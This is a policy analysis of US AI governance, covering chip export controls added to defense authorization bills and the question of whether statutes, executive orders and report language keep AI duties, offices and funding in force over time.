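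The Overwatch Act is much harsher than the GAIN AI Act, which would still have let Nvidia sell chips to China once American buyers had enough. Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Warren warned that corporate profits could override national security policy. In November, former Republican congressman Tiahrt used *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) to call for a bill that would not harm the AI chip industry. Later that month, ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported Scott Bessent's view that older Nvidia chips needed no more limits. His view does not directly contradict a ban on the newest chips, but it fits poorly with giving Congress a chance to block sales of other chips.

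Senator Tim Scott first publicly supported the bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott chairs the Banking Committee, which has jurisdiction over export controls. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. By then, the negotiators had made at least one concession. An earlier version would have banned ASML and similar companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised version would require American permission instead.

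Nvidia also had less to lose than in 2025. It had told investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped selling the licensed H200s, although it still earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips. At a hearing on the day of Scott's endorsement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, which weakened the case for relying on the existing rules. Banks complained at the hearing that Huang now claimed to support legislation the company had once fought.

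None of this was law by December 8. EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026) reported on December 7 that Scott was confident the three bills could pass that month. The final text was still not public when Responsible Statecraft's *Bombshell* (2026) reported that negotiators were likely to drop another contested measure. That measure would integrate some American and Israeli defense technology and intelligence work, including through "data fusion". Congressional Republicans had pushed for it, and it had been in the House bill since May. Critics, including former national security officials, said it would create security risks and make it hard for a future president to step back from the relationship with Israel.

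### Do defense bills carry only what leaders already agree on?

One explanation for this record, that defense bills carry measures on which committee leaders agree, fits the cases well. The related claim that negotiators drop measures with organized opposition is too simple.

| Measure | Defense bill | Main opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed sales ban on ZTE | FY2019 | The White House | Dropped, but purchasing bans passed |
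| Notice of investments in China | FY2024 | A House committee chairman | Dropped |
| Package of AI bills | FY2025 | Republican leaders and Cruz | Never added |
| COINS Act | FY2026 | No decisive opponent | Enacted |
| GAIN AI Act | FY2026 | Nvidia and the White House | Dropped |
| Preemption of state AI laws | FY2026 | State officials and members of both parties | Never added |
| Three chip bills | FY2027 | Nvidia, AMD and the Chinese government | Expected in the final text, but not law |
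| US-Israel technology measures | FY2027 | Campaigners and former officials | Expected to fall out |

The FY2025 package failed although much of the industry supported it, while the three chip bills reached the last stage of negotiations despite opposition from some of the world's richest companies. Outside opposition seems to matter mostly when it wins over someone who can stop a provision. The White House sided with Nvidia in 2025. In 2026, committee leaders in both chambers were willing to go ahead despite the company's objections, and the administration's position was less clear.

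Stopping a provision is also much easier than adding one. The White House helped remove the GAIN AI Act, but it could not get preemption into the same bill, even though the president publicly asked for it. Many people can block a provision, including committee chairs with jurisdiction, the four leaders of the armed services committees and a president who might veto the result. Lobbyists know to press these people, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the four armed services leaders.

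There are only eight cases here, and they are the ones that attracted attention. Once a provision has passed, it is also easy to assume that leaders must have agreed on it. The chip bills are a fairer test because the leaders' agreement and the companies' opposition were both on record before the final text came out. If the bills become law largely intact, organized opposition will look like a weaker obstacle than the record of 2025 suggested. If they are dropped at the last moment, it will be worth finding out who changed their mind.

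### AI as a contest with China

Critics object that a defense bill leads Congress to treat AI mainly as a competition with China. The measures that bind private companies are good evidence for this. Section 889, the DeepSeek bans, the COINS Act and the three chip bills all aim to keep technology or money from moving between the United States and China. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) found the same emphasis in both chambers' FY2027 proposals. A member who wants to limit how employers or schools use AI has no natural place for such a provision in a defense bill.

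The framing can also make Congress less careful about the costs, because members may hesitate to question even a badly designed rule, or one that mostly hurts American companies, if doing so makes them look weak on China. China's government objects too, as one would expect from the target of the controls. Its embassy in Washington said it rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the draft bill, Chow reports. Each new control may make the two countries less willing to cooperate on anything else, including the risks of AI.

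Defense bills also contain safety duties, including rules for DoD's own models and weapons. Section 6602 of the FY2026 act requires each intelligence agency to track the safety, fairness, lawfulness and effectiveness of its AI, and section 6603 calls for testing standards based on risk. In Kraus's view, the act as a whole shows an American approach that values both innovation and safety while seeking independence from China.

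Toh welcomes these duties because intelligence agencies use AI to search social media for threats, and a model that handles a language poorly could mark innocent people as dangerous while missing real plots. But Toh calls the framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden administration's 2024 guidance for national security agencies, which listed risks to address and ways to reduce them, such as independent reviews and protection for whistleblowers. Agencies could waive much of that guidance, and its future was uncertain, whereas the new statute at least makes some oversight a legal requirement.

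The reply answers the charge that Congress uses defense bills only to compete with China. But almost all the safety duties bind agencies, while the rules that restrict private business are almost all about China. Even the security standards for defense contractors, Toh notes, cover theft and tampering by adversaries but not the danger that American agencies could recover people's personal data from the commercial models they buy. Section 6602 comes closer to putting safety demands on companies. It has the intelligence agencies write model contract terms that would give the agencies more rights over data and make it easier to switch suppliers. The agencies do not have to use those terms, and a company with a product they badly want can refuse the terms.

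## Which instruments have lasted?

Statutes have kept AI duties in force more reliably than executive orders or report language, but they have not reliably kept offices staffed or active. An instrument can last in four senses: its text is still in force, the office it created still exists, its money and staff continue, or its work still serves the original purpose. It can last in some of these senses and not others. For example, GAO's September 2025 list of 94 current AI duties with government-wide effects includes one that requires a White House committee to advise the National Council for the American Worker on AI. That council no longer exists, but the 2019 executive order that imposed the duty is still in effect, so the duty remains.

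The tests also give mixed results for better-known cases.

| | Text | Office | Money and staff | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Statute in force | NIST | Five-year authorization ended with fiscal 2025, but work continues | Mostly kept, with a revision under way |
| DoD's Joint AI Center | The coordination duty behind it is in force | Merged into another office in 2022 | Moved to the new office | Mostly kept |
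| US AI Safety Institute | Never had its own statute | Exists as CAISI | Depends on NIST's yearly funding | Technical testing kept, less emphasis on safety |
| Chief AI Officers Council | Biden's order revoked, but a 2025 OMB memorandum keeps the council | Exists | Agencies supply the members | Shifted toward faster adoption |

### What ended with Executive Order 14110

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023, with more than 100 requirements for agencies. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on January 20, 2025. By then the Biden administration had reported that agencies had met the order's goals, apart from a few with 2025 deadlines, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). The revocation could not undo finished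 reports and guidance, so it mattered most for ongoing duties.

Biden's executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to set reporting requirements for companies developing "dual-use foundation models", powerful general models that could threaten national security, according to Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025). The order initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, protection against theft and safety test results. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office.

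No AI statute required the reports, so the duty to report ended with the order. A finished rule might have lasted longer, because the department would have had to repeal it separately. The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* lists other provisions that ended with the order, including protections for workers and consumers and instructions to study AI's risks.

Part of the idea returned in June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Trump's order expands voluntary government oversight of the most advanced models but doesn't require a license or approval before release. An earlier draft would reportedly have asked developers to share these models with the government for up to 90 days before release, but the signed version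 reduced this to 30 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

The government may therefore get some of the same information again after a gap of more than 16 months. But developers can now decline to provide it, and a later president could revoke the new order as quickly as Trump revoked the old one.

### What continued, and why

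Several duties continued because Congress had put them in statutes. They included NIST's risk framework, agencies' inventories of their AI uses, and AI training for federal employees who buy technology.

Both Biden's order and the AI in Government Act called for an OMB memorandum on agencies' use of AI, which makes the memorandum a useful test of which instruments last. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which led OMB to replace the Biden-era memorandum. OMB could not simply withdraw it because the act still required one. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) said the new policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration", although they kept much of the earlier administrative structure.

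The research resource pilot, the testing center at NIST and the Chief AI Officers Council also continued, although no statute required it, because the new administration found them useful. Desouza (2026) writes in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* that the Biden administration created the council to coordinate AI governance across agencies, while the Trump administration is focused on speeding up adoption. The council will end five years after its creation unless OMB's director extends it, according to GovCIO's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*.

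Executive orders can also last a long time if later presidents leave them alone. Trump's 2019 and 2020 orders on AI survived Biden's term, and GAO still listed duties from them in 2025. The January 2025 revocation left in place two recent Biden orders with AI provisions, on data centers and cybersecurity, but Trump revoked the data center order that July. All six executive orders on GAO's list are Trump's.

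Of the 38 current duties that GAO lists for the White House, the Commerce Department and GSA, 29 come from statutes. GAO left out duties that had already ended, so the count does not show how well statutes last compared with other instruments. Agencies also do not necessarily fulfill their current duties. By July 2025, they had carried out only four of the 35 recommendations GAO made in December 2023 for meeting their AI requirements.

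### The Initiative Office and the advisory committee

The FY2021 NDAA created a National AI Initiative Office to coordinate the government's AI work and a National AI Advisory Committee of outside experts. Both still have a legal basis, but neither shows much public sign of activity.

The White House launched the office in January 2021. The law requires it to have a director and enough staff to support other committees, consult the public and answer questions about federal AI work. MeriTalk reported that the director's post was vacant by 2023 and that the advisory committee urged the White House to fill it. In January 2025 the committee asked again for the office to be fully staffed.

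Lynne Parker, the office's founding director, returned to the White House that month, but in other roles. She left after the administration released its AI Action Plan, according to FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*. GAO still counted the office among ten federal groups that oversee or advise on AI, and PolicyRisk shows its statute in the U.S. Code as of April 2026. It is hard to tell from public sources who, if anyone, works there.

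Congress can require the White House to have an AI office, but it can't make the president rely on it. Other officials have had more influence over AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross over the administration's response to AI. GovCIO reports that Trump later chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

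According to GAO, the advisory committee was established in April 2022, after the January 1 deadline for its first report. It then published regularly, and NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) lists papers on AI safety, privacy and the testing of police AI tools.

The committee met online on January 28, 2025, eight days after the revocation. It voted for a draft report that recommended ten priorities to the new administration, according to Akin's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The draft (NAIAC, 2025) credits Trump with signing the act that established the committee, although he had vetoed that act.

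That appears to have been the committee's last public meeting. NIST's page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, updated in July 2026, says no meetings are scheduled and tells readers to email for a list of members. NIST still accepts nominations, and the page says the committee may be asked for advice on topics in Trump's AI Action Plan. The law requires a report at least every three years but sets no penalty for missing one.

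The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board was roughly comparable in that it also brought in outside advisers, but it was based on Biden's order. The department listed it among the advisory bodies to be terminated in 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. Advisory committees normally last two years unless the government renews them, The Fulcrum reports. The statutory committee has not provided a steady supply of advice, but a future president who wants outside advice on AI could revive it by appointing members and scheduling a meeting. The security board would have to be created again.

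CAISI, by contrast, has staff and work to do but no statute of its own. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. If the reports were right, the center had survived without one of its most useful products for the public.

The day before Budd's letter, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee put off possible changes to the center's funding. Congress would have to require publication to protect the center's public reports as well.

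### How provisions end

The section of the AI in Government Act that established GSA's AI center expired in December 2025. But GAO dates the center to 2019, before Congress passed the act, so GSA can probably continue similar work without that section.

Because of how the sunset is worded, OMB's delay in issuing its first AI memorandum and the later replacement of that memorandum may have extended its duty to update the guidance by more than three years. OMB must update the memorandum every two years for ten years after the first update. GAO counts from the April 2025 memorandum and puts the final deadline in April 2037. If OMB had issued its first memorandum on time in September 2021 and GAO had counted from then, the duty would have ended in 2033.

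Funding provisions also expire. The FY2021 NDAA authorized $4.8 billion for the National Science Foundation's AI work and $1.2 billion for an Energy Department research program, as well as money for NIST. The Energy Department and NIST authorizations ran only through fiscal 2025, according to Tiedrich and colleagues. Congress can keep funding a program after its authorization runs out, but supporters can no longer cite an agreed figure. One-year appropriations and the report language that comes with them need renewing even sooner.

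In January 2026, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) said the committee was considering how to reauthorize the National AI Initiative Act. PYMNTS's *OSTP Official Lays Out Details on White House AI Initiatives* (2026) reported that the hearing also covered a proposed $325 million cut to NIST and the agency's loss of staff. Reauthorizing the act would not by itself solve either problem.

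Congress sometimes ends reporting duties in bulk. The FY2016 NDAA set many of DoD's older recurring reports to end two years after enactment, and the next year's act extended a list of them until the end of 2021. Bulk termination saves staff from writing reports that nobody reads, but a useful report can be lost too if no member asks to keep it. These terminations covered duties older than the main AI provisions, and Congress has since given several AI reports their own end dates.

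Congress can also repeal a single duty in a later NDAA or another law, as it did with the intelligence agencies' annual deepfake updates. Such a repeal can be one line in a long bill, so it can be as easy to miss as the original rider.

Reorganization can leave a law referring to an office that no longer exists. The FY2021 NDAA expanded the Joint AI Center's regular report to Congress to cover AI standards, but DoD soon folded the center into a new office. A successor office can take over such a duty, but congressional staff may have to check that it does.

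The main provisions have very different end dates.

| Instrument | Provision | Began | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2019 NDAA | DoD's duty to coordinate AI | August 2018 | None |
| Fiscal 2021 spending law | GSA's AI center | December 2020 | December 2025 |
| Fiscal 2021 spending law | OMB's memorandum on agency AI | December 2020 | April 2037, by GAO's count |
| FY2021 NDAA | NIST's duty to maintain the AI RMF | January 2021 | None |
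| FY2021 NDAA | National AI Initiative | January 2021 | January 2031 |
| FY2023 NDAA | Inventories of agencies' AI uses | December 2022 | February 2028 |
| FY2025 NDAA | Annual reports on autonomous weapons | December 2024 | December 2029 |
| FY2026 NDAA | AI Futures Steering Committee | December 2025 | December 2027 |
| FY2026 NDAA | AI model assessment team | December 2025 | December 2030 |
| Report language | A reported $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute | Fiscal 2024 | Applied to fiscal 2024 |
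| Executive order | Trump's order on trustworthy AI in government | December 2020 | None |
| Executive order | Biden's Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 |
| Standalone law | AI Training Act | October 2022 | None listed by GAO |

### Is the comparison fair?

Statutes may have outlasted Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked, partly because they required less of companies. The order made companies disclose information about their most valuable products, while the surviving statutes mostly require agencies to write guidance, hold meetings and publish lists. A new administration has little reason to fight over a voluntary framework. If Congress had required these disclosures by law, Trump might have asked it to repeal the requirement, or the Commerce Department might have barely enforced it.

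Biden used an executive order partly because Congress had not passed broad AI legislation. Contested policies are therefore more likely to end up in executive orders, which would make orders look short-lived even if their legal form had no effect on how long they lasted.

Statutory protection has not had a hard test either. Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers from January 2025, but the House Science Committee was considering how to renew the National AI Initiative Act rather than repeal it. The act may have survived because few people wanted to repeal it.

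Comparing riders with standalone laws is harder still. Once enacted, they have the same legal force, and repealing either takes another law, so any difference in how long they last must come from their contents, their sunsets or the support they keep in Congress. The AI Training Act, a standalone law, is about as modest as many NDAA provisions. It requires OMB to provide yearly training and update it at least every two years.

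Becoming a rider also had no consistent effect on how long a bill's provisions would last. It halved the duration of the inventory requirement but gave NIST's AI duties a more permanent legal basis.

Stalled bills have never been in force, so they can't show which instruments last. Nobody knows whether the CREATE AI Act would have protected the research resource from budget cuts, or whether a law establishing the AI Safety Institute would have preserved its emphasis on safety. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed, but it mainly regulates people and online platforms, so its survival would be weak evidence that a duty to publish an inventory would last.

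A fair test would compare duties of similar cost and difficulty that Congress or the president imposed through different instruments at about the same time. For example, a researcher could compare annual training requirements in a standalone law, an NDAA and an executive order, ideally at the same agency. The study would have to include duties that had ended, and check all four kinds of durability at set times, such as two and five years after each duty began. It should also cover at least one change of party in the White House. There are probably too few AI laws for this, so the researcher might have to add similar duties on cybersecurity or data. For DoD, the researcher would also need access to reports the department gives Congress privately.

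The statutory requirement for the inventories expires in February 2028. Trump's 2020 order also requires them and has no end date, so it will outlast the statute unless it is revoked or Congress renews the statute.
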